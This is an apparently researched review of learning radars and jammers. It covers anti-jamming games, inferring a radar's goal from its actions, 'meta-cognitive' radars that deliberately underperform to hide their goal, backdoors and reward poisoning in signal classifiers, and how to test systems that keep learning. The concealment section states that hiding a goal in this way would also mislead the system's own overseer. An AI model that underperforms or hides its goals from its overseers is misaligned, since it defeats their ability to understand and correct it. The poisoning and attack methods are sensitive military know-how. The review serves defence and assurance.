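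A regret guarantee can still limit how badly the radar does. If a radar picks each of three frequencies equally often, a jammer that has to choose without knowing the radar's choice will match it a third of the time on average. On Liu and colleagues' scale, where 0 is a clear echo and 1 a drowned one, this strategy averages at most about a third, assuming unjammed echoes are clear. The best fixed strategy does at least as well. After ten seconds, the regret bound adds at most 0.04 a pulse, so the learning radar's average is at most about 0.37, even against a jammer that learns.

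This limit would fail if the jammer could identify and match each frequency before that part of the pulse ended. That may be realistic, since a jammer can detect a frequency in a small fraction of that time. The limit also applies only to the average, so an operator can't use it to predict when the bad periods will come.

Outer bounds don't depend on either side's strategy. For example, the simulated radar can't gain a fourth frequency by learning. However, bounds can be too wide to help an operator much. Haigh's figure of more than a thousand settings per transceiver implies at least 10^301 combinations, even if each setting has only two values. Engineers can limit frequency and power, but they can't examine every combination within those limits. Limits on transmissions also don't fully limit their effects, because whether a permitted pulse disrupts a friendly radio depends on where that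 radio is and what it is receiving.

### Why a predictable radar is easy to jam

Suppose the radar in the previous section's two-channel contest uses channel 1 in 90 per cent of rounds. An operator who always guesses channel 1 will be right 90 per cent of the time, and a jammer that always jams channel 1 will block 90 per cent of transmissions. If the radar uses each channel half the time, both figures fall to 50 per cent, the lowest possible. An operator with the same information as the jammer can therefore predict this radar's channel exactly as often as the jammer can block it.

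Some designs reward randomness directly. Garnaev and Trappe (2022), in *A Sophisticated Anti-jamming Strategy for a Joint Radar and Communication System*, model a system that switches between tracking a target and sending messages, while a jammer tries to guess which it is doing. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. The system's payoff is

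(1 − w) × expected SINR + w × entropy

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

In one of the jamming conditions in their numerical example, radar mode gives a SINR of 1.63 or 1.99, depending on the jammer's choice, and communication mode gives 1.05 or 0.77 (as plain ratios, not decibels). If the system knows that this condition applies, their formulas give the following results:

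| Weight on entropy (w) | Time in radar mode | Expected SINR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.42 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.34 |

Full unpredictability reduces the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio by about 18 per cent here. It also has some benefit, since with no weight on entropy the system would never send a message.

An overseer who knew the payoffs could calculate the 64 per cent in advance but could not predict which mode would come next. Garnaev and Trappe prove that the game has only one equilibrium when w is strictly between 0 and 1, and they treat this as a sign of stability. That seems too strong if both sides are learning, because the two-channel contest also has only one equilibrium and ordinary learners spiral away from it.

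### Inferring a goal from actions

An opponent may also try to infer a system's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward that would explain the system's observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows how a drone could use a test from economics to infer the goal of a radar that is tracking it.

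The test checks whether a shopper's purchases fit any consistent set of preferences. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2 on Monday, and the shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends £10 on four apples and two pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only £8 on Monday, so the shopper seems to prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost only £8 on Tuesday, which implies the opposite. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed preferences can explain both choices.

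For a radar, the target's manoeuvres play the role of prices. The radar's purchases are the measurement precision it devotes to each part of the target's motion, and it has a limited budget for them. The target varies its manoeuvres and records how the radar responds. If α_k is the list of prices in round k and β_k the list of purchases, a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat says that a consistent goal exists exactly when there are numbers φ_k and positive numbers λ_k such that

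φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k α_k · (β_s − β_k)

for every pair of rounds s and k. Roughly, φ_k is how much the radar values its purchases in round k, and λ_k is how much it would value a slightly larger budget. Fifty rounds give 2,450 inequalities in 100 unknowns, which a computer can check with standard methods.

If the data pass, the target gets a set of goals the radar might have, since many goals lead to the same choices. It can use this set to predict a range for the radar's future responses, and so choose better countermeasures.

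Other researchers have extended the approach. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates a target that learns a radar's reward during the encounter. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) presents a method for inferring several goals at once, because a single goal may not explain the behavior of a radar that switches between tasks. *Inverse Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes how a target can infer when a radar will stop observing and declare a detection.

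A radar can also use these methods against a jammer. Pattanayak, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive ECCM for Mitigating Smart Jammers*, simulated 50 exchanges in which a radar estimated a jammer's goal and used the estimate to choose its next signal. The estimate improved over time, and the jammer's payoff fell. But the jammer didn't learn, its goal stayed fixed, and the radar knew the general form of that goal from the start.

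Learning makes the inference harder, because a system with a goal may fail the test if it hasn't yet found the best actions for that goal. Krishnamurthy treats this case separately, with a method that tracks a changing reward. The observer needs at least a noisy measurement of the direction in which the learner is adjusting its strategy. This is hard to get from an opponent in a real engagement, but an overseer could get it from inside the system.

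### Radars that hide their goals

*Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) proposes a "meta-cognitive" radar that deliberately performs slightly worse to defeat this kind of inference. If the opponent can measure the radar's responses exactly, the radar changes them so that its true goal only just passes the test. The opponent can't rule that goal out, but it looks like a poor explanation of the radar's behavior.

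If the opponent's measurements are noisy, even an ordinary radar with a consistent goal will appear to break some of the inequalities. The opponent therefore calculates how far it would have to loosen the inequalities for the data to satisfy them. It concludes that the radar has no consistent goal only if this amount is larger than noise would normally explain. At a significance level of 5 per cent, the test wrongly reaches that conclusion about an ordinary radar at most 5 per cent of the time.

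The meta-cognitive radar tries to cause the mistake much more often. It chooses its responses by weighing its loss of performance against the probability that its true goal will fail the test. The researchers simulated 20 rounds with three parts to each response, and varied the weight on concealment:

| Weight on concealment | Error rate, 5% test | Radar's loss | Error rate, 10% test | Radar's loss |
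|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 | 19% | 0.004 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.008 | 34% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 | 36% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 | 79% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 | 80% | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.3 |

The researchers describe this as a small sacrifice for a large effect. That seems right for moderate concealment, although they don't give a unit for the loss. The best possible score with their performance measure and manoeuvres is about 1.2 a round, so a loss of 0.043 is probably no more than about 4 per cent. The loss of 0.3 for complete concealment from the 10 per cent test is harder to interpret, because it would be about 1 per cent if it is a total over all 20 rounds but 30 per cent if it is a fraction of the best score.

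The individual figures are also rough. Against the 5 per cent test, the loss falls from 0.077 to 0.05 as the weight on concealment rises from 10,000 to 100,000, even though the opponent makes more mistakes. This may be because the search method relies on random estimates and can settle on responses that are only locally best.

In a fuller study, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) found that the size of the changes needed for the same degree of concealment depends heavily on the radar's goal. One performance measure required changes about ten times smaller than another. The study's assumptions favour the radar. It knows which inference method the opponent uses and how noisy the opponent's measurements are, and it receives a batch of manoeuvres before it has to respond. The opponent doesn't know that the radar is hiding anything. The researchers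 leave the case of an informed opponent, who might stop trusting the test, to future work.

A system can hide its goal and still be predictable. As the weight on concealment grows without limit, the radar ends up giving the same response whatever the target does. This response reveals nothing about the radar's goal, but anyone can predict it.

Concealment that misleads the opponent would also mislead an overseer on the radar's own side who judged it only by its transmissions. To tell deliberate concealment from a fault, the overseer would need to know the radar's true goal and how much weight it puts on hiding that goal.

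### What an overseer can know that an opponent cannot

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) studies how a system can make its goal clear to a friend while hiding it from an enemy. In one example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two at factory A and two at factory B. Only the friend has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friend knows exactly which two it is delivering, but the enemy is still left with six possible pairs.

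This works only because the two observers have different information, and the truck has to know what each of them can see. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that a system may still have to be less clear to its friends in order to confuse its enemies. For a radar, the equivalent of the barcode database could be its logs, its stated objective and the seed of its random number generator. (A seed is the starting value that determines every number the generator will produce.)

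Knowing the random seed helps an overseer predict a system's next action, but not its actions much further ahead. For example, a radar might choose between two channels, starting with equal probabilities and a learning rate of 0.1, and find out after each pulse how both channels would have performed. To choose, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses channel 1 if the number is below its current probability for that channel. An overseer with the seed and the current strategy knows the next choice for certain, while a jammer without the seed can only guess.

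After that, the forecast depends on the jammer. Each pulse moves the radar's log-odds up or down by 0.1, depending on which channel the jammer chose. After ten pulses, the probability of using channel 1 could be as low as 27 per cent or as high as 73 per cent. The overseer can be sure of the radar's choice only if the random number falls outside that range, which happens 54 per cent of the time. After 50 pulses, or a twentieth of a second at 1,000 pulses a second, the chance of being sure falls to about 1 per cent. The overseer could look further ahead by assuming how the jammer will behave, but the forecast would then depend on how accurate that assumption is.

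Knowing the system's stated objective doesn't let operators predict its next action either, because the best way to pursue that objective depends on what the opponent does. The objective may also not stay secret for long, since inverse reinforcement learning is designed to infer objectives from observed behavior.

Logs are more useful. If they record the starting strategy, the learning rule, the seed and everything the radar received, engineers can recompute each strategy and each choice. Chaos is much less of an obstacle here than in forecasting, because errors grow rapidly when each side reacts to the other, and in a replay the opponent's moves are already fixed. Under multiplicative weights, a strategy depends only on its starting point and each option's total payoff so far, so a small error in the log causes only a small error in the reconstruction.

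Storage is unlikely to be a problem for a system this simple. Saving all 81 of the simulated radar's probabilities after every pulse, at eight bytes each, would take about 2.3 gigabytes an hour. Engineers could also use the logs to work out how the radar would have responded to the same jamming with a slower learning rate, but not how the jammer would have reacted to that slower radar.

The overseer keeps this advantage only while it has the information and the opponent does not. The overseer may be able to read an uncrewed aircraft's logs only after it lands, or over a radio link that the opponent is trying to jam. If the opponent obtains the seed and the current strategy, it can predict the next pulse as well as the overseer can.

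### Do explanations and displays help operators?

No study found so far tests whether explanations or displays help people who operate cognitive radios, radars or jammers. The closest evidence comes from other fields and is mixed.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which people worked with AI helpers in a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants started with what the researchers call "impressively wrong mental models" of the AI. Explanations improved their understanding of it and the joint performance of person and AI. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, so watching a learning system may not be enough to understand it.

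Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, even incorrect ones. It also describes an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations left people less satisfied and slowed them down, which would matter for an operator with only seconds to act.

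*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study closer to electronic warfare, compares two ways of explaining an AI that detects intrusions into drone systems. It measures how much operators trust the AI and whether they abandon a correct first judgement after seeing incorrect advice from it. A trial with radar operators would need a similar measure, because a display could increase their confidence without improving their decisions.

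Such a trial would also have to use a system that keeps learning. If the system's strategy changed as quickly as in the two-channel contest, an accurate explanation could be out of date before the operator finished reading it.

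## Can an opponent shape what the system learns?

An opponent can influence what a system learns just by transmitting, because the system learns from the signals it receives. A false signal can cause an error that persists after the signal stops, and the update that introduces the error can look like an improvement. Simulations support this for individual radios, but there is no good evidence that bad behaviour can spread between learning radios. The proposed defences work against some opponents, but each relies on an assumption that a capable opponent might be able to break.

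### Errors that outlast the signal

Clancy and Goergen (2008), in *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, distinguish two ways of misleading a cognitive radio. False signals make a radio that follows fixed rules choose badly while they last. If the radio learns, the signals can also change what it learns about which choices work, and it may keep acting on those lessons after the signals stop.

In one example, an opponent jams a radio whenever it switches to a faster way of sending data. A radio with fixed rules stays in its slow mode until the jamming ends. A learning radio might permanently associate the fast mode with low data rates and stop using it.

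How long the error lasts depends on how the radio learns. Suppose that, without interference, each transmission delivers two units of data in fast mode and one in slow mode. The radio keeps an average for each mode, uses the one with the higher average, and tries the other once in every 100 transmissions. If an opponent blocks the radio's first 20 fast transmissions, the fast mode's average is zero. After the jamming stops, the radio needs 21 successful fast transmissions to bring that average above 1. This takes about 2,100 transmissions, and if the radio never tried the other mode, it would stay in slow mode indefinitely.

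A false signal can have a more lasting effect on a radio that learns from it. Some cognitive radios are allowed to use a licensed user's frequency only while that user is silent. Someone who imitates the licensed user can drive these radios off the frequency, but they return when the imitation stops. Other radios also learn the licensed user's pattern of use to predict when the frequency will be free. Clancy and Goergen point out that imitation while these radios are learning leaves them with bad predictions, so they go on missing chances to use the frequency. *Spectrum Sensing Security in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2010), a University of Maryland thesis, simulated a related attack, in which a hostile user got a self-taught signal classifier to draw its boundaries in the wrong place and so passed as the licensed user.

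Encryption doesn't prevent any of this. It protects the content of messages, and related methods let a receiver check who sent them. But a radio learns which settings work by measuring things like power, noise and errors, and interference carries no signature to check. The measurements may also be accurate and still mislead the radio. In the fast-mode example, the transmissions did fail, but the radio wrongly predicted that they would keep failing.

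### Could bad behaviour spread?

Clancy and Goergen also suggest that one radio's learned behaviour could lead its neighbour to learn the same behaviour, and so spread across a whole area. They call this a cognitive radio virus. It would spread without any code passing between the radios, even if they never communicate directly. By contrast, the AI-driven computer worm described in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* copies itself between devices.

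They argue that radios sharing spectrum already push each other towards similar behaviour, so an opponent might be able to push them towards something harmful. That makes the idea conceivable, but they don't identify or test any specific behaviour that would spread this way.

Later work has often taken the virus for granted. Hou, Yeung and Wong (2012), in *A virus spreading model for cognitive radio networks*, simulated how fast it would spread if it existed, and found that the time to infect a whole network grew exponentially with its size. The survey *Deep Learning Frameworks for Cognitive Radio Networks* (2024) lists the virus alongside ordinary attacks such as jamming. It says the virus's impact, rather than the time it takes to spread, grows exponentially with network size, which is a more alarming claim.

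The closest thing to a demonstration is a simulation in *Ecology-Based DoS Attack in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Cheng and Chen, 2016), with about one hostile radio for every 10,000 ordinary ones. The hostile radios broke the rule against transmitting at the same time as licensed users, and the ordinary radios adjusted their behaviour to the payoffs they received. When staying silent earned nothing, all the ordinary radios ended up breaking the rule, even though the hostile ones were programmed to stop once enough others had joined in. When silence earned 8 points, compared with 10 for a successful transmission, rule-breaking rose, then fell as the radios began to interfere with each other.

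However, Cheng and Chen built part of this result into their model. They assumed, based on the "broken windows" theory of crime, that a radio gains nothing from breaking the rule unless it detects others breaking it. The simulation therefore shows that rule-breaking could spread among radios designed to respond to it this way. No study found so far shows it spreading among real radios.

### When a better score helps the opponent

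Clancy and Goergen describe a radio that scores its settings on power use, data rate and security. Suppose power use is the same for every setting and the score is the data rate plus twice the security level. An opponent could exploit this by interfering only when the radio uses strong encryption.

| Setting | Data rate | Security level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption, no interference | 10 | 2 | 14 |
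| Strong encryption, with interference | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Weak encryption | 10 | 1 | 12 |

The radio learns to use weak encryption. If the rules allow both settings, this update breaks none of them, and it raises the measured score from 11 to 12. It also makes the radio's messages easier to read, which may be what the opponent wants.

Checking an update's score and whether it follows the rules is therefore not enough to approve it. The approver would need to see which setting changed, know that the score used to be 14, and ask who might have caused the drop. People can make the same mistake as the radio. Clancy and Goergen imagine an engineer who finds that a link fails whenever encryption is on, blames the encryption, and turns it off.

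Low regret doesn't solve the problem either. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that in some games, an opponent can exploit multiplicative weights and similar methods to earn more than it could by committing to any fixed strategy. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) attributes this to the learner's memory of everything the opponent has done. An opponent that changes its behaviour over time can leave the learner responding to conditions that no longer exist.

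This kind of exploitation can't work for long in a zero-sum game, where low regret keeps the learner's average payoff near or above its equilibrium payoff. But a radio's score is rarely the exact opposite of what its opponent wants. In the encryption example, the radio's score ends up only two points below where it started, while the opponent may gain access to all its messages.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that no efficient method can find the opponent's best strategy in every game, although a crude strategy was enough in the encryption example. The opponent benefits from knowing how the system learns and what it is trying to achieve. Keeping both secret therefore helps protect the system, but Krishnamurthy's methods may let the opponent infer the goal.

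A stricter standard, low swap regret, requires that the learner couldn't have done much better by replacing every use of one option with another. According to *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), this prevents the opponent from doing significantly better than it could with a fixed strategy. It would not protect the radio in the encryption example, though, because interfering whenever the radio uses strong encryption is a fixed strategy, and weak encryption scores best against it.

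### Recent experiments on classifiers and learning radios

Many systems rely on a classifier, a trained model that identifies the signals they receive. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* tested nine neural networks that identify which of ten types of jamming a radar is facing. On 1,000 simulated signals, all nine were right more than 98 per cent of the time, and six made no mistakes.

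The researchers then made small changes to the signals without using knowledge of the target network's inner workings. On average, 67 per cent of the altered signals fooled the network, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method. When they designed the changes on one family of networks and tested them on another, the average ranged from 43 to 77 per cent. The study simulated distortion on the way to the receiver but transmitted no real signals. Still, it shows that high accuracy on ordinary signals is a poor guide to how a classifier will cope with deceptive ones.

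These networks weren't learning during the test, so an error on one signal wouldn't affect how they handled later ones. The harm could last longer in a radar that learns in use, because if it misidentified the jamming, it might associate what it learned with the wrong type of jammer and act on that later.

An opponent may also be able to tamper with the training data. In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) simulated a backdoor in classifiers that recognise eleven ways of encoding data in a radio signal. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when it receives a particular pattern. Their pattern took up about 4 per cent of a signal.

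With one type of network, the backdoor worked 69 per cent of the time in very noisy conditions and 80 per cent in clear ones. Accuracy on ordinary signals stayed almost the same, so an approver who looked only at that score would have accepted the model. Standard detection methods did poorly, and one caught only about 8 per cent of cases.

The attacker in this study could also change the labels on the training data, which an opponent who only transmits can't do directly. The risk is greater if a system labels its own recordings, or if engineers label unfamiliar signals in a hurry between missions.

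In two other studies, an attacker tampered with the reward itself. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) simulated a radio that learned to control both its own transmissions and a panel that reflected them towards the receivers. The radio's reward was mainly the data rate. An attacker falsified the reward whenever the radio was doing well, which led the radio to settle on a worse strategy. The paper reports the results as curves of data rate, averaged over ten runs, and gives no success rate for the attack.

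In a similar simulation, Tashman and Cherkaoui (*When Critics Disagree*, 2026) found that occasional false rewards did more harm when the attacker timed them to sensitive moments in the learning than when they came on a fixed schedule. The attack also removed much of the benefit of a larger reflecting panel.

Both studies assume an attacker with considerable access. Tashman and Cherkaoui's attacker can see some of the learner's internal estimates and change its recorded rewards. An opponent outside the system could influence the reward only by changing what the radio receives, so these results probably overstate what such an opponent could do. Encryption and authentication could still help if the false rewards arrive over a hijacked feedback link.

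### Plausibility checks

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* also tests a defence that discards suspicious rewards. The radio calculates the average and spread of its first ten rewards, then ignores any new reward more than two standard deviations from the running average. In the simulation, this kept the data rate higher and steadier under attack.

The method assumes that the first ten rewards are honest and that false ones stand out. If recent rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter accepts anything between 0.8 and 1.2, so a patient opponent could keep false rewards within that range. Tashman and Cherkaoui didn't test their attack against this filter.

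The filter can also reject accurate measurements. If a new jammer suddenly cut the real reward from 1 to 0.3, the radio would ignore the evidence it needed to respond. In the fast-mode example, the filter would have had no false measurement to reject.

Other checks look for deceptive signals directly. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) found that a detection network did better as the disturbance became stronger. Training a classifier on deceptive signals worked relatively well if the attacker used the same type of deception as in training. A learning opponent therefore has good reason to use weaker disturbances and types of deception that were not used in training.

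Clancy and Goergen suggest checking learned beliefs against known principles. For example, a radio might learn that using a wider band of frequencies reduces how much data it can send, which appears to contradict information theory. But they note that the belief could be correct in practice, because a wider band may overlap with a neighbour's interference. Learning is useful partly because it finds things engineers did not expect, and a strict check would reject some of them.

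A radar might also become better at deciding when to try new strategies and when to rely on old ones. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a "metacognitive" radar design that does this, but says its use against deception is still unexplored.

### Comparison with other radios

A radio could compare its readings with those of other radios and accept only what most of them report. Suppose a false signal has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each of five radios, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least three is about 16 per cent, so a majority vote nearly halves the risk.

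If the opponent's transmitter is powerful enough to affect all five radios in the same way, the risk stays at 30 per cent. Comparing the radios therefore helps only if the opponent can't reach them all, or if they differ enough not to make the same mistake. Using different classifiers may help, but *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* shows that the same altered signals can often fool different kinds of network. The study doesn't report how often the networks make the same wrong identification. If they disagreed, a vote could still expose the error.

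Sharing information badly can make a network easier to attack. Clancy and Goergen describe a network in which every radio changes frequency if just one detects a television signal, so an attacker who deceives one radio can make them all switch. They also warn that if radios learn as a group, an attacker who controls a few of them may be able to influence the rest. Requiring radios to earn trust through good behaviour would help against careless attackers, but a patient attacker could behave well until it was ready to attack.

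A radio could also check where a signal comes from or which device sent it. Comparing a transmitter's location with a list of known television towers can expose an impostor, but no such list exists for an opponent's mobile equipment. Radio fingerprinting identifies individual transmitters by small differences in their signals, but Clancy and Goergen warned that attackers might alter their fingerprints. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) studies attacks on this method.

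### Learning only in trusted surroundings

The simplest way to keep an opponent from influencing what a system learns is to let the system learn only where the opponent can't transmit. Clancy and Goergen propose this for radios that can't keep re-examining their beliefs and letting old ones expire. They add that outside auditors should check that no hostile signals are present during learning.

This assumes that the opponent can't reach the test range, the simulator or the data. Salmi and Bogucka's backdoor shows that a secure location isn't enough if the training data come from elsewhere. Recordings of an opponent's signals are especially problematic because they are the most relevant data available, but the opponent fully controlled what it transmitted.

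It also assumes that the opponent will behave in the field much as it did in the training data, which would be wrong if the opponent had held some settings back for war, as Haigh warned.

Clancy and Goergen note that a radio that learns only offline, from observations that don't depend on the settings it tries, is immune to the kind of manipulation in the encryption example. This defence gives up learning during the mission. They add that such a radio doesn't need a learning component at all, since engineers could reduce its behaviour to fixed rules.

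## Can a system be tested in advance if it keeps learning in use?

Engineers can test how a system learns before deployment and, if the system is small enough, prove properties of a fixed version of it. They can't test the version that will exist halfway through a mission, because what the system learns by then will depend partly on what its opponent does. There is especially little evidence about how a system performs against an opponent that is also learning, since many published tests leave this case out.

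### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. Validation checks whether it does what its users need in real conditions. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is good enough for a stated use.

A system can pass verification by meeting its specification and still fail validation because the specification doesn't match its users' needs. Suppose a specification requires a radar to reach a signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio of 3 decibels within 2,500 pulses against a jammer that follows a fixed rule. Liu and colleagues' best algorithm would meet this requirement in simulation. But if the radar's users expect to face jammers that learn, the specification describes the wrong kind of jammer.

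Some researchers use "validation" and "verification" differently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) groups validation with testing as sources of observed evidence, and links verification to formal guarantees.

A certifying authority also needs a reason to think that test results apply to the system in the field. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, call this reason the argument and think it is what fails when a system changes in use. The test results may be accurate and the requirements sensible, but the results no longer describe the system people are using. Their study covers agents built on large language models, not radars, but this problem affects any system that learns after its test.

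### Why test results lapse

The radar in the first section's example starts by using two frequencies equally. A test at that point would correctly show that a jammer that has to guess can block only half the radar's pulses on average. If a jammer then always jams the first frequency, the radar will be using the second more than 99 per cent of the time after fifty updates, which take a twentieth of a second. A jammer that switched to the second frequency at that moment would block nearly every pulse until the radar adapted. The test result would be out of date, although nobody had changed the software.

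Normal testing practice has no way to detect that a system has changed through learning. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They found that these practices treat evidence as valid until someone declares a change to the system. A system that changes through experience never triggers that declaration. Classified programmes may handle this better than the public documents suggest.

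There are also few alternatives. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) write in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that testers have mature methods for hardware, fewer for software, and fewer still for software that improves itself by learning.

Testing every situation in advance is impossible, because the number of possible combinations of settings grows too quickly. Ten settings with ten values each give 10 billion combinations. At 1,000 pulses a second, trying each combination once would take 116 days. With two more settings it would take almost 32 years, and real transceivers have far more settings.

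Testers usually deal with this by sampling. For the ten settings above, about 120 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values. This works well if faults come from one or two settings at a time and the system always responds to the same situation in the same way. A learning system can respond differently to the same situation, because its response depends on what has happened to it before.

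Testers therefore have to consider histories as well as settings. Liu and colleagues' radar has 81 possible pulses. If its jammer also had 81 options, a sequence of five pulses could play out in about 12 billion billion ways. Trying each once, at five milliseconds per sequence, would take nearly two billion years.

### Testing how the system learns

Haigh proposes validating the learning process instead of the learned model, because the model will change after deployment. Haigh lists twelve learning goals for testers to evaluate alongside ordinary performance, including how much data the system needs, how well it handles surprises, whether it can estimate its own confidence, and how its performance changes over time. Haigh also mentions stability and "learning rate", which here means how quickly the system learns from new examples and depends only partly on the step size η.

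Haigh names these measures without setting pass marks, so testers would have to decide what counts as good evidence. To test learning speed, they could change the conditions many times and record how long the system takes to recover, paying most attention to the slowest recoveries. To test stability, they would need to look at how much its behaviour varies as well as the averages, and check that it can still do what it could before.

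To test how a system handles surprise, testers need kinds of signal that the developers left out of training. New recordings of familiar signals would be too easy. Testers can also check the system's confidence by comparing its estimates with its results. If it rates 1,000 identifications as 90 per cent certain, about 900 should be correct. This should also hold for unfamiliar signals, where misplaced confidence is likely to do the most harm.

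These measures can conflict. In the two-channel contest, a larger step size helps the radar respond sooner but also makes the swings grow faster. A pass mark for speed is therefore of little use without one for stability.

Testers also need to repeat the learning many times, because the same process can produce systems that behave differently. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) trained several copies of Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The copies had the same training data and reached similar average rewards, but they failed in different situations outside that data. Some could fail to slow down in poor conditions if the highest recent reading of congestion was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on whether the readings went above a certain level.

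If a learning process completes 300 independent runs without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than 1 per cent of runs. If each run lasts ten seconds, the test takes only 50 minutes. But the result applies only when conditions, including the opponent, are like those in the test.

### A naval experiment with continual learning

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea et al., 2023) describes a US Navy design for a system that keeps learning after deployment. The researchers eventually want to use it to track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. Several neural networks classify each image, and another component weights each network's answer by that network's estimated reliability.

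Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserved one only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserved set either fails them or performs worse. A human supervisor must also approve the replacement, unless operators turn this requirement off.

The design can't measure its accuracy directly during use, because nobody labels the incoming images. It relies instead on trust scores, such as how much a new image differs from the training data. In the experiments, these scores correlated with accuracy.

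The researchers tested parts of the design on small images of rotated handwritten digits. One network, trained on 80 images rotated by up to 10 degrees, correctly classified every test image rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but 22 per cent of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. A separate network, which compared new images with the training data, could detect that the new images were unfamiliar, and its signal was stronger the further they were rotated.

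They then trained the whole group of networks on rotations of up to 20 degrees and kept rotating the incoming digits. Retraining made no significant difference to accuracy when the images changed quickly, but when they changed slowly, the version that replaced its old training data fastest stayed accurate well outside its original range.

This evidence is modest because the researchers averaged only three runs for each case. It is also unclear how much the speeds differed, since the researchers describe a change of 10 degrees a step in the "quick" trials and 5 to 20 degrees a step in the "slow" ones. Still, the finding that learning helps only if the surroundings change slowly enough is plausible. It matters for radars and jammers because an opponent can choose how quickly to change.

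The design also includes a component that would simulate likely future data and another that would use the simulation to certify the system for a set period. Goodman and colleagues leave experiments on both to future work. Forecasting the data may be feasible for a camera above a ship's deck, but for a radar the forecast would also have to include the jammer's future behaviour.

### Scripted, frozen and learning opponents

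Testers can use a scripted opponent, which follows rules that somebody wrote, or a frozen one, which learned its strategy earlier and no longer changes. Both make tests easy to repeat, so engineers can find out why a system failed. An opponent that keeps learning during the test is more realistic, but each run may go differently, so testers need many more runs.

Results against a simple opponent can be misleading. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers trained one agent only against a fixed baseline opponent and another partly by self-play, where an agent practises against versions of itself. The first agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1 but lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7. The researchers had expected training in imagined games to prepare the first agent for unfamiliar opponents, but concluded that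 it had not.

Perin and Badia's jamming simulations, described earlier, point the same way.

Even a skilful frozen opponent can't search for the weaknesses of the system under test. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained extra agents to disrupt other agents in four StarCraft II tasks and two driving tasks. The victims' success rates fell from between 72 and 100 per cent to between 0 and 28 per cent. A test without such an agent would have shown only the higher figures. These were games and simulations, so the size of the drop may not carry over to radars.

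A test must also give the learning opponent a realistic amount of time and information. A one-minute test against an opponent that starts from nothing may be far too easy, because a real opponent could have spent months practising on recordings or a simulation of the radar.

### Why success against one learner doesn't carry over

When both sides learn, each side's behaviour determines what the other learns from. If the opponent in a test differs from the one in use, the system gets different experience and in effect becomes a different system. Even two opponents with the same learning rule can have very different effects on it.

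Suppose a radar in the two-channel contest has a learning rate of 0.1 and faces a jammer that uses the same rule at a rate of 0.001. Near the 50/50 equilibrium, swings grow each round by a factor of √(1 + ab), where a and b are the two learning rates. At 1,000 rounds a second, they would grow by about 65 per cent in ten seconds. If the jammer's learning rate were also 0.1, this would take a tenth of a second. A ten-second test against the slow learner could make the radar look fairly stable, even though it would quickly become unstable against the fast one.

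A radar that uses the standard optimistic learning rule settles into stable behavior only if the jammer uses the same rule.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) found similar effects in game strategies that language models had helped to develop. It compared the best strategies from six sources by playing them against each other in 1,800 games. One strategy did better than another in direct matches despite scoring lower against the standard set of opponents. Strategies from one source won less than 30 per cent of games against many of the opponents they hadn't met in training.

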